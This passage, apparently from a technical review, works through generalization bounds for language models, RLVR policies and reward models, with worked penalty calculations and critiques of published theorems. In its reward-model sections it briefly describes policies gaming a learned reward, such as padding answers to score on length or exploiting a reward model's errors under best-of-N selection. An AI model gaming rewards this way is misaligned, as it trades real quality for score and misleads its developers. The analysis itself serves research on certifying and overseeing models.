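| GPT-2, 774 million | Rounding after training | 10.47 | 89.5% | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 47.5% | 14.97 |
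| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 2 bits per weight | 6.39 | 58.3% | 14.97 |

Top-1 error is how often the token the model ranks as most likely to come next is wrong. At exactly two bits per weight, the penalty on this error is about 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Subtracting these penalties from the bounds leaves errors of roughly 41% and 38% on the text itself. The larger model has the worse bound even though it probably predicts better.

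GPT-2's bound of 7.6 bits reflects more than word frequencies, because simple tables recording which tokens follow which all had bounds of at least 10.5 bits. But a version of GPT-2 that saw only the last four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits, so nearly everything the 7.6-bit bound guarantees requires only a few words of context.

The theorem also doesn't cover new contexts, because the left side of the inequality averages over the contexts in the training text and redraws only the next token. The equivalent theorem for a reward model would cover fresh judgements on the pairs it was trained on, but not new pairs. Lotfi and colleagues argue that many contexts allow many different next tokens, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens by memorising the old ones. They also estimated the left side for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using LLaMA2 to redraw the tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation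 with accuracy on other tasks. That supports using the left side as a measure of quality, but a correlation across one family of models does not extend the theorem to new contexts.

Another approach counts internal features instead of weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2, whose measured loss was 7.37, and 13.60 bits for Google's Gemma-2B, whose measured loss was 6.43. Guessing would give a loss of 15.62 bits for GPT-2 and 17.97 bits for Gemma-2B. With a smaller calibration set, the GPT-2 bound rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous.

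### Models that grow with their data

For a given computing budget, developers get the lowest loss by training on about 20 tokens per weight. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, studied models trained in this proportion. They bound the same quantity as the token-level work but replace Azuma's inequality, which always uses the largest possible range of the loss, with one that takes account of how much the loss actually varies. Leaving out a negligible term, the bound is

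$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \mathcal C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C} + \sqrt{2\mathcal C} + \text{rounding gap}$$

where 𝒞 is the length of the model's description in nats per training token, *V* is the vocabulary size and Σ measures the variation in the loss. The √(2𝒞) pays for blending the predictions with uniform guessing, which caps the loss. The rounding gap is the increase in training loss from storing the weights in fewer bits.

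In the paper's worked example, a model stored at three bits per weight has 𝒞 of about 1/9. The vocabulary term adds 1.2 nats, the blending 0.5, the rounding 0.1 and the variation 0.03. Together they add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2, while guessing would give a loss of about 11. With Azuma's inequality, the description length alone would have added at least 2.6 nats.

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, at four bits per weight. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it failed to compress properly. Both the bound and the measured loss improved as the models grew. But the two largest parts of the penalty, the vocabulary and blending terms, do not shrink with model size at a fixed number of bits per weight. To argue that they should, the researchers estimated how much information training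 puts into a model by adding up how far the loss at each step exceeded the final loss. On this estimate, information grows more slowly than the number of weights. However, one part of the calculation is not a strict limit, and for the Pythia models the estimate gave looser bounds than counting bits did.

### A prior over prompts

Developers can also adapt a language model by rewriting its prompt instead of changing its weights. A prompt is short, so it adds little to the bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* sets a prompt's prior probability to the chance that a language model would write it after reading a short description of the task. The paper credits Akinwande and colleagues with a similar method in 2023, whose bounds were often within a few points of the test error but relied on thousands of examples.

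The newer experiment used only 150 to 300 labelled comments to tune a prompt that detects hate speech. The prompt with the best bound was "Is this hate speech?", which takes 17.4 nats to encode. With 90% confidence, its error was at most 46.8%, and its test error was 11.2%. A much longer prompt, tuned for accuracy alone, had a lower training error but took 83.3 nats to encode, and its bound was 163%. Its test error was 14.1%, a difference small enough to be noise.

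A bound just under 50% from so few examples is a real advance on earlier work, but a held-out test would have given a tighter one. With 150 to 300 comments set aside for testing, the margin at the same confidence would be 6 to 9 points.

### True text and generated text

All the next-token bounds apply to a model continuing existing text. When the model generates an answer, it continues its own words, and an early mistake can lead to a context unlike anything in the training data. If each token had a 1% chance of introducing an unrecoverable error, 87% of 200-token answers would contain one.

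Low loss on human text is also compatible with very bad writing. A model could write half its documents as a person would and fill the other half with gibberish. It would still give every human document at least half the probability that a perfect model of human writing would give it. Its total loss on the document would be at most one bit higher, or 0.002 bits per token for a document of 500 tokens. The bound for compressed GPT-2 exceeded the measured loss by 1.59 bits per token, so a bound that loose can't rule out the gibberish.

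The versions of LLaMA2 trained for dialogue have looser bounds than the original models because dialogue training, though meant to make them more useful, made them worse at predicting ordinary text. Finzi and colleagues accept that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than its loss on natural text.

### A guarantee for generated answers

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the quality of a model's own answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than a reward model checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests. A correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, so the expected reward is the model's accuracy.

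That expectation covers two sources of chance, the prompt and the answer the model happens to sample. The distribution of answers changes from one candidate model to the next, whereas the proofs for compression bounds compare all candidates on the same random data. The Gumbel-max trick solves this by moving the randomness outside the model. At each position, one draws a separate noise value ξ_v for every token *v* in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest value of

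$$a_v + \xi_v, \qquad a_v = \ell_v/\tau$$

where ℓ_v is the model's raw score for the token and τ is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each ξ_v equals −ln E_v, where E_v is an exponential waiting time with mean 1.

This gives every token its usual probability. The token with the highest a_v − ln E_v has the lowest E_v e^{−a_v}, which is an exponential waiting time with rate e^{a_v}. The chance that a token has the shortest waiting time is proportional to its rate. Token *v* is therefore chosen with probability e^{a_v} divided by the sum of e^{a_u} over all tokens *u*, which is the ordinary sampling rule.

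Once all the noise ξ for an answer has been drawn, the answer is a fixed function g(x, ξ; h) of the prompt, the noise and the model. Every candidate can then face the same prompts and the same noise. Theorem 1 in the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model *h* satisfies

$$\mathcal R(h) \;\ge\; \hat{\mathcal R}(h) - \Delta\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

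Here R(h) is the expected reward, R̂(h) is the average reward over *m* training prompts with *n* answers each, and Δ is the range of the reward, which is 1 for accuracy. C(h) is the number of bits used to describe the change from the base model, and the 2 ln C(h) term accounts for marking where the description ends.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality twice, dividing the allowed chance of failure among models according to their prior probability. The training prompts may be easier than average, which accounts for the 1 in the bracket. The sampled answers may also be better than average for those prompts, but there are *mn* independent samples, so this error is smaller by a factor of √n.

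The theorem requires answers to every training prompt, which takes a lot of compute. A corollary allows evaluation on a random subset of m₀ prompts. It adds another penalty of Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2m₀) and changes ln(2/δ) in the main penalty to ln(3/δ).

### Less than a kilobyte of training

The bound depends on the final model's description, not on how the researchers found the model. Zhu and colleagues could therefore use a large model to search for a good solution and then compress what it had learned. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and took four steps.

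1. **Teacher.** They trained a copy of the model with RLVR, using an ordinary set of LoRA matrices (an adapter).
2. **On-policy distillation.** A student model wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. This gives feedback on every token, while RLVR gives only one reward per answer. On mathematics, training rewards were 10% higher than when the student learned from RLVR directly.
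3. **Tiny adapter.** The student could change only 16 numbers in each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in all. Fixed random matrices turned these numbers into changes to the full weights.
4. **Quantization.** They rounded each number to one of five levels and gave common levels shorter codes. The description also includes the five levels themselves and the choice of how many levels to use.

The resulting descriptions are 3,426 to 7,987 bits long, less than a kilobyte each. In programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the numbers fell on a single level near zero, so they took especially few bits to encode.

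The mathematics penalty can be calculated from the published figures. The description length C is 7,726 bits, so C ln 2 is 5,355. Adding 18 for 2 ln C and 4.1 for ln(3/0.05) gives 5,377. Dividing by twice the number of training prompts (456,285) and taking the square root gives 0.077. With 64 answers per prompt, the bracket multiplies this by 1.125, for a main penalty of 8.6 points. Evaluating only 4,096 prompts adds 2.2 points, so the total is 10.9. The same calculation works for the other tasks.

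| Task | Training prompts | Description (bits) | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These totals match the paper's report that the bounds lie 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The totals should be about 0.6 points higher if the researchers chose the number of rounding levels by comparing results on the same 4,096 prompts, because the calculation would have to allow for that choice. The bounds are also 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so the guaranteed accuracy includes some of the gain from training. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter, used in place of the tiny adapter on the same model, gave vacuous bounds.

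Some of the improvement over the base model may come from learning the required format. The checker for general knowledge accepts only answers in a specified box, and the checker for database queries reads the answer from between specified tags. A few thousand bits could easily be enough for a model to learn such rules, though the paper does not separate this effect from better reasoning.

Independence is another concern, because the 2.5 million database queries involve only 16,583 databases. The theorem can cover new queries about those databases, but a guarantee for new databases would need to count each database as one observation. This would raise the main penalty from under 4 points to more than 40.

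Zhu and colleagues state two limits. Their experiments stop at 4 billion weights, and nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy. The guarantee also fails if the prompts in use come from a different distribution than the training prompts, although a separate theorem in the paper covers this case when labelled data from the new distribution is available.

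Even so, the result avoids a problem that arises with reward models, which is that training changes the policy's answers. The checker evaluates the new answers directly, so only the prompts need to come from the same distribution as before. A developer could replace the checker's verdict with a reward model's score, provided the score is bounded and the reward model was fixed before the prompts were drawn. The theorem would then guarantee a high score on the policy's own answers, but it would not guarantee high true reward or rule out overoptimization.

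### Whose errors does the bound count?

Zhang and Louis object that the complexity term of compression bounds stays flat as the training set grows. They also found, in experiments with image networks, that the compressed network's training error made up most of the bound and rose with the size of the training set until it was close to its test error.

Language models show a similar pattern. The document-level bound of 12.12 bits is 7.77 bits above the loss of an ordinary GPT-2, and the compressed model's worse predictions account for 6.18 bits of that gap. In three of the four RLVR tasks, distillation and rounding lower accuracy by 6 to 11 points, which is about the size of the penalty for generalizing to new prompts.

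This is a strong objection to using the bounds as an explanation. It matters less for certification if people use the compressed model, because its errors are then the relevant ones. But the developer must still accept a weaker model than the one training first produced, because the certificate applies only to the compressed model.

For certification, the held-out bound is a stronger alternative. Each RLVR training run used 200 batches of 64 prompts, or at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics prompts. Even if the teacher and student were each trained at three learning rates, at least 83% of the prompts would have gone unused in training. Testing on 4,096 of those would give a margin of 1.9 points at 95% confidence, compared with 10.9 for the compression bound. The held-out bound would also apply to the more accurate teacher, without compression.

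*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies compression bounds to language models that judge other models' outputs, a role close to that of a reward model. Its bounds cover the single compressed judge that a developer would deploy. Averaging over randomly drawn judges might give a tighter bound, but the paper does not use this approach because running several judges for each decision would be slower and more expensive.

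## What could such a bound certify on the reward model's own kind of data?

If a reward model replaces the checking program, the theorem by Zhu and colleagues guarantees only a policy's score. A bound on the reward model's own error is a separate result that needs its own proof.

### The score and its correctness

Tang and colleagues prove bounds on the score for RLHF. One of their lemmas starts from "a given reward function" with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over *n* independent prompts, every posterior *Q* over policies satisfies

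$$|J(Q)-\hat J(Q)| \;\le\; (1+2\beta\tau)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here J is the score minus the KL penalty, averaged over all prompts, and Ĵ is the same average over the *n* sampled prompts. As before, β sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the reference policy, and τ is the clipping level for the log-probability ratio inside the penalty. A companion lemma covers the case where only a limited number of responses are sampled per prompt.

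The lemma needs nothing from the reward function except its range. It would hold equally well if the reward were the length of the response, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and it would then certify a high score for a policy that pads every answer. For a learned reward *r* and a true reward r* on the same scale,

$$\mathbb{E}[r^*(x,y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)]$$

A bound on the score limits only the first term on the right. The last term is how much the reward model overrates the policy's own responses on average. If a certificate guarantees a mean score of at least 0.80 and the overrating averages 0.30, the mean true reward could be as low as 0.50. If developers trained the reward model on the same prompts, the penalty would have to cover the reward model's description as well as the policy's.

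Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, observe that conventional RLHF methods come with no performance guarantees at all.

A bound on the reward model itself limits how often the model disagrees with labellers on new pairs from the same source. The bound holds whether or not a true reward exists.

### A hypothetical reward model in 7,726 bits

Suppose a developer turns a fixed base model into a reward model by training a tiny adapter on 50,000 independent pairs, then compresses the adapter to 7,726 bits, the size of the mathematics policy in the RLVR experiments. Suppose also that the compressed model gets 25% of the training pairs wrong. The compression penalty is calculated as it was for the policies. The adapter's description contributes 5,355 nats, marking where it ends adds 18, and 95% confidence adds 3. Dividing the sum by twice the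 number of pairs and taking the square root gives a penalty of 0.232. The bound therefore guarantees an error of at most 48.2%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The kl form of the bound lowers this limit only to 47.6%.

Using 3,426 bits, the size of the programming policy, cuts the penalty to 15.5 points. Using nine times as many pairs divides either penalty by three. The table shows the resulting bounds, all for a training error of 25%. Its last column gives the number of fresh labelled pairs at which the held-out bound has the same margin.

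| Independent observations | Bound at 7,726 bits | Bound at 3,426 bits | Fresh pairs with the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,333 | 81.8% (vacuous) | 62.9% (vacuous) | 5 or 11 |
| 50,000 | 48.2% | 40.5% | 28 or 63 |
| 75,000 | 43.9% | 37.6% | 42 or 94 |
| 450,000 | 32.7% | 30.2% | 251 or 564 |

It is not known whether a reward model would stay accurate under such compression. The policies kept most of their teachers' accuracy, but the base model probably already had much of the skill their tasks required. An error of 25% would be slightly better than the 27.6% of InstructGPT's much larger reward models on new comparisons by labellers from the training groups.

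### When fresh labels are the better buy

The two bounds differ only in that the one computed on training pairs includes a term for the model's description length. With a 7,726-bit description, one fresh pair narrows the margin as much as about 1,800 training pairs, and with a 3,426-bit description, as much as about 800. If the developer had set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 pairs for testing, the margin would have been 1.7 points instead of 23.2, and the guarantee would have applied to the uncompressed reward model. Training on 10% fewer pairs is very unlikely to lower accuracy by the 21 points needed to offset the narrower margin. The RLVR paper's theorem for labelled data from a new distribution also has no description-length term, because developers choose the model without using those data.

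The usual argument for a training-set bound is that labels are scarce, but scarcity weakens the compression bound most. With 500 pairs, the penalty for a 7,726-bit description would be 232 points. Only very short descriptions suit small datasets. For example, the penalty for the 17.4-nat prompt for detecting hate speech would be about 14 points on 500 examples.

A better case is a large old dataset that nobody can extend. Suppose a panel of medical specialists compared 450,000 pairs of answers, the developer trained the reward model on all of them, and the panel has since disbanded. New labels from other doctors would test the model on a different distribution, so a bound computed from the old pairs may be the only one available for that panel's judgements.

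A training-set bound also helps when developers have reused their test set too often to rely on its scores. If they recorded 1,000 candidates, correcting for the choice among them widens the margin on 5,000 held-out pairs only from 1.7 to 3.1 points. But if they adjusted the reward model for months in response to test scores and kept no count, nobody knows how many candidates to correct for. The compression bound holds for every model the code can describe, so it requires no record of the search, though the developer must still fix the code and the base model in advance.

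### Prompts and labellers in common

The table assumes independent observations, and preference datasets usually contain fewer of them than their size suggests. A typical example is UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset that *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes as 64,000 annotations built from four model-written responses per instruction. Four responses yield up to six pairs, which share a prompt and often a response.

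The safe correction is to count each prompt as one observation. At six pairs per prompt, 50,000 pairs come from 8,333 prompts, so both bounds in the table's first row are vacuous. At the same ratio, 450,000 pairs count as 75,000 observations. If each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 annotations counts as one observation, the bounds are 45.5% and 38.7%.

This correction is probably too harsh, because six pairs contain more information than one. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) face the same difficulty in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, which analyses InstructGPT's practice of splitting a ranking of *K* responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The sample size in their error rate is the number of prompts, however many pairs each one yields.

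Repeated annotators raise a similar problem, but whether it matters depends on what the certificate claims. Suppose 50 people label 1,000 pairs each. If the developer assigns every pair to one of them at random, and the certificate covers only those 50 people, the pairs can still be independent. If it covers people in general, the dataset contains only 50 observations of people, and both compression bounds are vacuous. Even a held-out test with 50 new labellers, each counted once, would have a margin of 17 points. Measured differences between groups of labellers may be much smaller than this. InstructGPT's reward models, for example, lost under three points on new labellers. But a worst-case theorem must also cover larger differences.

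### Noise and disagreement

The bound still holds when labels are noisy, because the label is part of the example and the next labeller will be noisy too. But noise limits how low the bound can go. If InstructGPT's labellers judged independently, even the best possible reward model would disagree with an individual labeller on about 16% of pairs. With 50,000 pairs and a 7,726-bit description, the bound on that model's disagreement rate would still be about 40%.

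Noise also prevents a small model from getting a good bound by memorising the labels. If 16% of 50,000 labels differ at random from the majority preference, recording which ones differ takes about 32,000 bits, four times the length of the model's whole description.

It is tempting to subtract the 16% and treat the rest as the rate of real mistakes. This works only if labellers are unanimous on every pair where the model opposes the majority. Otherwise some labellers side with the model on those pairs, which makes the excess smaller than the rate of mistakes. In general, the excess disagreement is

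$$R - R_{\min} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{\text{model opposes the majority}\}\,(1-2\eta)\big]$$

where η is the chance that a labeller departs from the majority on that pair. Ten points of excess could mean that the reward model is wrong on a tenth of all pairs, all of them cases where people are unanimous. It could also mean that the model is wrong on half of all pairs, all of them cases where people split 60–40. A certificate for average disagreement cannot tell these apart, although the first reward model might be dangerous and the second merely has unusual tastes.

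Some disagreement remains with any scorer. If most people prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, any three scores get at least one of the comparisons wrong.

Finally, a bound only limits the reward model's disagreement with whoever supplied the labels. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, so a bound computed on that dataset limits disagreement with GPT-4. Extending it to people would require a separate limit on how often GPT-4 and people disagree.

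### Base models that have read the answers

The base model adds nothing to the code length in the calculation. Zhu and colleagues justify this by listing everything the decoder has before training, including the frozen weights, the adapter's placement and the random seed. The argument holds only if the frozen weights don't depend on the preference data.

Public datasets make this hard to guarantee. If the base model had memorised all the pairs and their labels during pretraining, a very short adapter could make it output the memorised labels. Training error would be close to zero, the description would be a few bits long, and the formula would give an excellent bound for a model that might do no better than chance on new pairs. The experiments by Liu and colleagues use a base model from 2025 and a dataset from 2023, so exposure was possible, though there is no evidence that it occurred. The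 held-out bound has the same weakness if the test pairs are public. Using labels that were collected after the base model was finished, or that were never published, avoids the problem for both bounds.

### Moving the guarantee to the deployed model

The bound covers the compressed reward model, and a developer will often prefer to use the original. There is a cheap way to connect them, because comparing two reward models requires no human labels. Whenever the original errs on a pair, either the compressed model errs as well or the two rank the pair differently. Therefore

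$$R_{\text{original}} \;\le\; R_{\text{compressed}} + P(\text{the two models rank a pair differently})$$

A developer can estimate the last term by sampling new prompts and responses from the same source and running both models. With 100,000 such pairs, the margin on the estimate is 0.4 points. If the models differed on 8% of pairs, the best 7,726-bit bound in the table would rise from 32.7% to 41.1% for the original model. Confidence would fall to 90%, because the bound and the estimate may each fail 5% of the time. The method works only if compression changes few rankings, and it can't show that the original model is better than the compressed one.

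### Error against a true reward

None of these bounds involves a true reward, but theorems about reward learning do, because they assume that a true reward generates the labels. They usually assume that the chance of a labeller preferring one response follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with the true reward in place of the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation, in which the reward stands for whatever the annotators were responding to on the sampled data. If annotators favour a confident tone, the "true" reward in such a theorem is partly a reward for that tone.

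The simplest case, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analyse, is a reward that is linear in *d* fixed features. The features usually come from a pretrained model with its last layer removed, and training chooses only a weight vector θ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the score differences between the compared responses. The constant *C* is unspecified, so this form can't produce a number. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an explicit version for the linear case. If the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space, the right side becomes

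$$\frac1\zeta\sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\ln(2/\delta)}+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where ζ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the score differences that the model class allows.

With 4,096 features and 50,000 independent pairs, the square root is 0.295. If score differences cannot exceed 2 points, ζ is 0.105 and the bound is 2.8 points, which is not much use because the largest possible error is 4. With 450,000 pairs, the bound falls to 0.94 points. If score differences can reach 5 points, ζ is 0.0066 and the bound for 50,000 pairs is 44 points, even though no error could exceed 10.

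One can compute a bound for a frozen model with a trained final layer, and with enough data the bound is informative. But it assumes that the true reward is exactly linear in the frozen model's features, which nobody can verify from the comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's training could change the features as well as the final layer.

### Why the general bounds resist calculation

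Chen and colleagues object that earlier results for nonlinear reward models lead to "uncomputable bounds". Some of these bounds depend on the complexity of the whole class of reward functions, some depend on the unknown optimal parameters, and some, such as the nonlinear bound by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, contain a constant that doesn't shrink with more data.

Chen and colleagues replace the optimal parameters with the learned ones. Their bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

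$$\Sigma \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\eta_i\,\nabla\eta_i^{\top}$$

in which ∇η_i is the gradient, with respect to the network's parameters, of the score difference on pair *i*. They note that the bound is "empty" if this eigenvalue is zero. For a large network, it always is. The matrix is a sum of *n* terms of rank one, so its rank is at most *n*. With 50,000 pairs and 4 billion parameters, almost every eigenvalue must be zero.

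More data wouldn't necessarily help. In many networks, scaling one layer up and the next one down leaves every score unchanged. The gradient has no component along such a change for any input, so the smallest eigenvalue stays at zero even with unlimited pairs. A constant added to every score also keeps it at zero, since the constant cancels in each comparison. The reward model in Chen and colleagues' experiment has no constant in its output layer. It has 84 parameters and scores the movements of a simulated running robot. The experiment reports the model's accuracy and its correlation with a known reward.

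Their more practical finding is that accuracy depends on which comparisons are collected. After training on 100 comparisons, they added 50 more. Accuracy rose from 73.4% to 77.4% when they chose the additions at random, and to 96.4% when they chose them to increase the smallest eigenvalue.

Other theorems avoid individual parameters and depend on Rademacher complexity. Without distribution shift, the estimation bound by Ackermann and colleagues limits the excess loss over the best reward model in the class to

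$$4\,\mathfrak R_n + C_\ell\sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac2\delta}$$

where C_ℓ is the largest possible loss. With 50,000 pairs, the last term is only 0.012 times C_ℓ. But a network that can produce any pattern of score differences of plus or minus 2 on its training pairs has a complexity of at least 2, so the bound is at least 8. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has a complexity term of the same kind. It clips the scores to keep the loss bounded and adds a "triangle-curl" term for preferences that do not fit a single scale. Its authors separate the sources of error usefully, but a larger network reduces the approximation error while potentially increasing the complexity.

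Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, do not assume that the reward is linear or that the network can represent it exactly. They bound the true reward lost by choosing the top-scored response instead of the best one. Apart from unspecified constants, the bound shrinks like

$$N^{-\beta/[(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)]}$$

where *N* is the number of pairs, *d* the dimension of the input, β the smoothness of the true reward, and α a measure between 0 and 1 of how clearly people prefer the best response. Clear preferences help a good deal. If the squared error of the scores is 0.01, the corresponding bound is proportional to 0.22 without any condition on clarity and approaches 0.01 as α approaches 1.

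More data lowers the bound much less when the input has many dimensions. With β = 2 and α close to 1, ten times as much data lowers it by 28% for 10 input dimensions, but by only 0.1% for 4,096. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also prove a convergence rate for deep networks on embeddings. They stress that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so many uses don't require estimating the true reward's exact values.

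### A formula with numbers in it

One theorem does supply explicit constants in its error limit. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The change in the policy's log-probabilities serves as an implicit reward. For *K* human values, each with two clusters of *Q* examples, their error limit is

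$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

With ten values, this is vacuous at 500 examples per cluster, 5.5% at 875 and 0.4% at 1,000.

The limit holds only with a stated probability, though, and in the main version of the theorem this is at least

$$1 - 8KQ^{9/4}\exp\!\Big(-\min\big(c\sqrt Q/5,\; Q^{3/4}/256\big)\Big)$$

for an unspecified constant *c*. At 875 examples per cluster, the amount subtracted is more than 100 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Whatever the value of *c*, the probability stays below zero until *Q* reaches about 160,000, or 3.2 million examples in all.

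The assumptions are also far from ordinary preference data. Every example in a cluster has the same preferred and rejected responses, training changes only the last layer, and the model fits all its training examples. The clusters must be extremely tight, with a typical distance of at most about 0.07 between an example and its cluster's centre, while the centres for and against a value are 2 apart. Im and Li checked that real embeddings of statements about personality have roughly the assumed directions. This supports their qualitative conclusion that more diverse values require more examples of each, but it doesn't make the formula a certificate.

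Work on the structure of datasets has a similar use. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) represents responses as points in a network, linked by human comparisons and by similarities learned in pretraining. Uncertainty about two responses' relative reward depends on the paths between them. In the paper's analysis, building responses as branches of a shared tree can reduce this uncertainty by a factor that grows like log n / log log n. Policies trained this way won 65% of comparisons against baselines on average. But the analysis assumes that the trained reward model draws approximately optimal inferences from the network. The growth rates describe a type of dataset, and they would be the same for a badly trained reward model as for a good one.

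*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) likewise relates ranking accuracy to how well the comparisons connect the responses and how far apart their rewards are. The ranking of two responses flips only when the estimation error exceeds the gap between their rewards. This result can guide data collection, but the true gaps are unknown.

### The nearest thing to a computed bound

No published work appears to report a nonvacuous PAC-Bayes or compression bound for a neural reward model trained on preference pairs. The compression bounds for language-model judges are closely related. The nearest theorem about reward models themselves is a PAC-Bayes bound by Liu and colleagues.

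Their reward model first converts a prompt and its responses into random variables. One set of variables gives the weights of objectives such as safety and helpfulness, and another describes features of each response, such as coherence. The model then computes scores from these variables. With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem limits its ranking error by

$$R \;\le\; \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{D+\ln(1/\delta)+\tfrac52\ln N+8}{2N-1}}$$

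where *D* is the sum, over all *N* training pairs, of the variables' KL divergences from fixed priors. Liu and colleagues expect the penalty to become small with enough data. But *D* gains a new term with every pair, and a short argument shows that the right side always exceeds 50%.

1. Suppose the model drew its variables from the priors. The features of both responses would come from the same distribution, so the model would err at least half the time (the theorem counts ties as errors).
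2. The actual variables for pair *i* have some divergence D_i from the priors. By Pinsker's inequality, this can lower the probability of an error by at most √(D_i/2).
3. Averaging over the pairs gives a training error of at least 1/2 − √(D/2N).
4. The penalty is larger than √(D/2N), so adding it brings the total above 1/2.

The theorem therefore can't certify any reward model of this kind, no matter how accurate the model is or how large the dataset is. The divergence grows with what the model learns about each input, and the model has to learn something about the responses to rank them. A useful PAC-Bayes bound would instead count a divergence for the network's weights once and divide it by the number of pairs.

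The method may still be an improvement. On a cleaned subset of UltraFeedback, it ranked 92.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model. If those pairs were not used in training or selection, applying the held-out bound to that accuracy would certify a level of agreement with GPT-4's labels.

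## Does any bound survive when the policy moves away from the training data?

The bounds so far cover new comparisons from the source that supplied the training pairs. Optimising a policy against the reward model changes that source, because the policy can't raise its average score on a prompt without changing how often it writes each response. The usual RLHF objective, which is the score minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution that shows how large the change can be:

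$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one response scores a point higher than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of e^{1/β}. At β = 0.05, which Ackermann and colleagues used for several of their policies, the factor is 485 million.

Much milder optimisation can already make a held-out bound fail. Suppose a reward model misranks 31.2% of pairs from the reference policy, the limit in the first section's example, and that its errors all fall on pairs in which both responses score highly. Let *u* and *v* be the fractions of the reference policy's responses that score below each response in the pair, and suppose the model errs whenever *uv* exceeds 0.323. It then misranks 31.2% of ordinary pairs, but 66% of pairs when best-of-2 selection picks each response and 94% with best-of-4, both worse than a coin flip. Real reward models may not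 err in this pattern, but the held-out bound doesn't rule it out.

### The coverage coefficient

A theorem about the policy's own outputs must include some measure of how far they have moved from the training data. Tang and colleagues use one based on the χ² divergence. Let *e* be the reward model's error on a response, which is its score minus the true reward, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let D_train be the distribution of prompts and responses behind the reward model's training data, and D_π the distribution in use. The derivation has three steps.

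1. The policy's expected score differs from its expected true reward by the average of *e* over D_π. Any KL penalty is the same in both and cancels.
2. Let *w* be the ratio D_π/D_train, which tells how many times more likely each prompt and response has become. The average of *e* over D_π equals the average of *we* over D_train.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares.

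The χ² divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over D_train. Since *w* averages 1, the average of w² is 1 + χ², so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}}_{\text{coverage coefficient}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}$$

The coverage coefficient is 1 if the policy has not moved away from the training distribution. If the policy keeps only a region that held 1% of that distribution, *w* is 100 in that region and the coefficient is 10.

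This example also shows that the inequality can't be improved without further information. If the reward model is exactly right outside the region and wrong by one point inside it, its root-mean-square error on the training distribution is 0.1. Its average error on the policy's outputs is 1, exactly ten times as much.

The result requires the coefficient to be finite. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so policy training alone doesn't make the ratio infinite. But if users write in a language that never appeared among the labelled prompts, the ratio is undefined and the theorem gives no guarantee.

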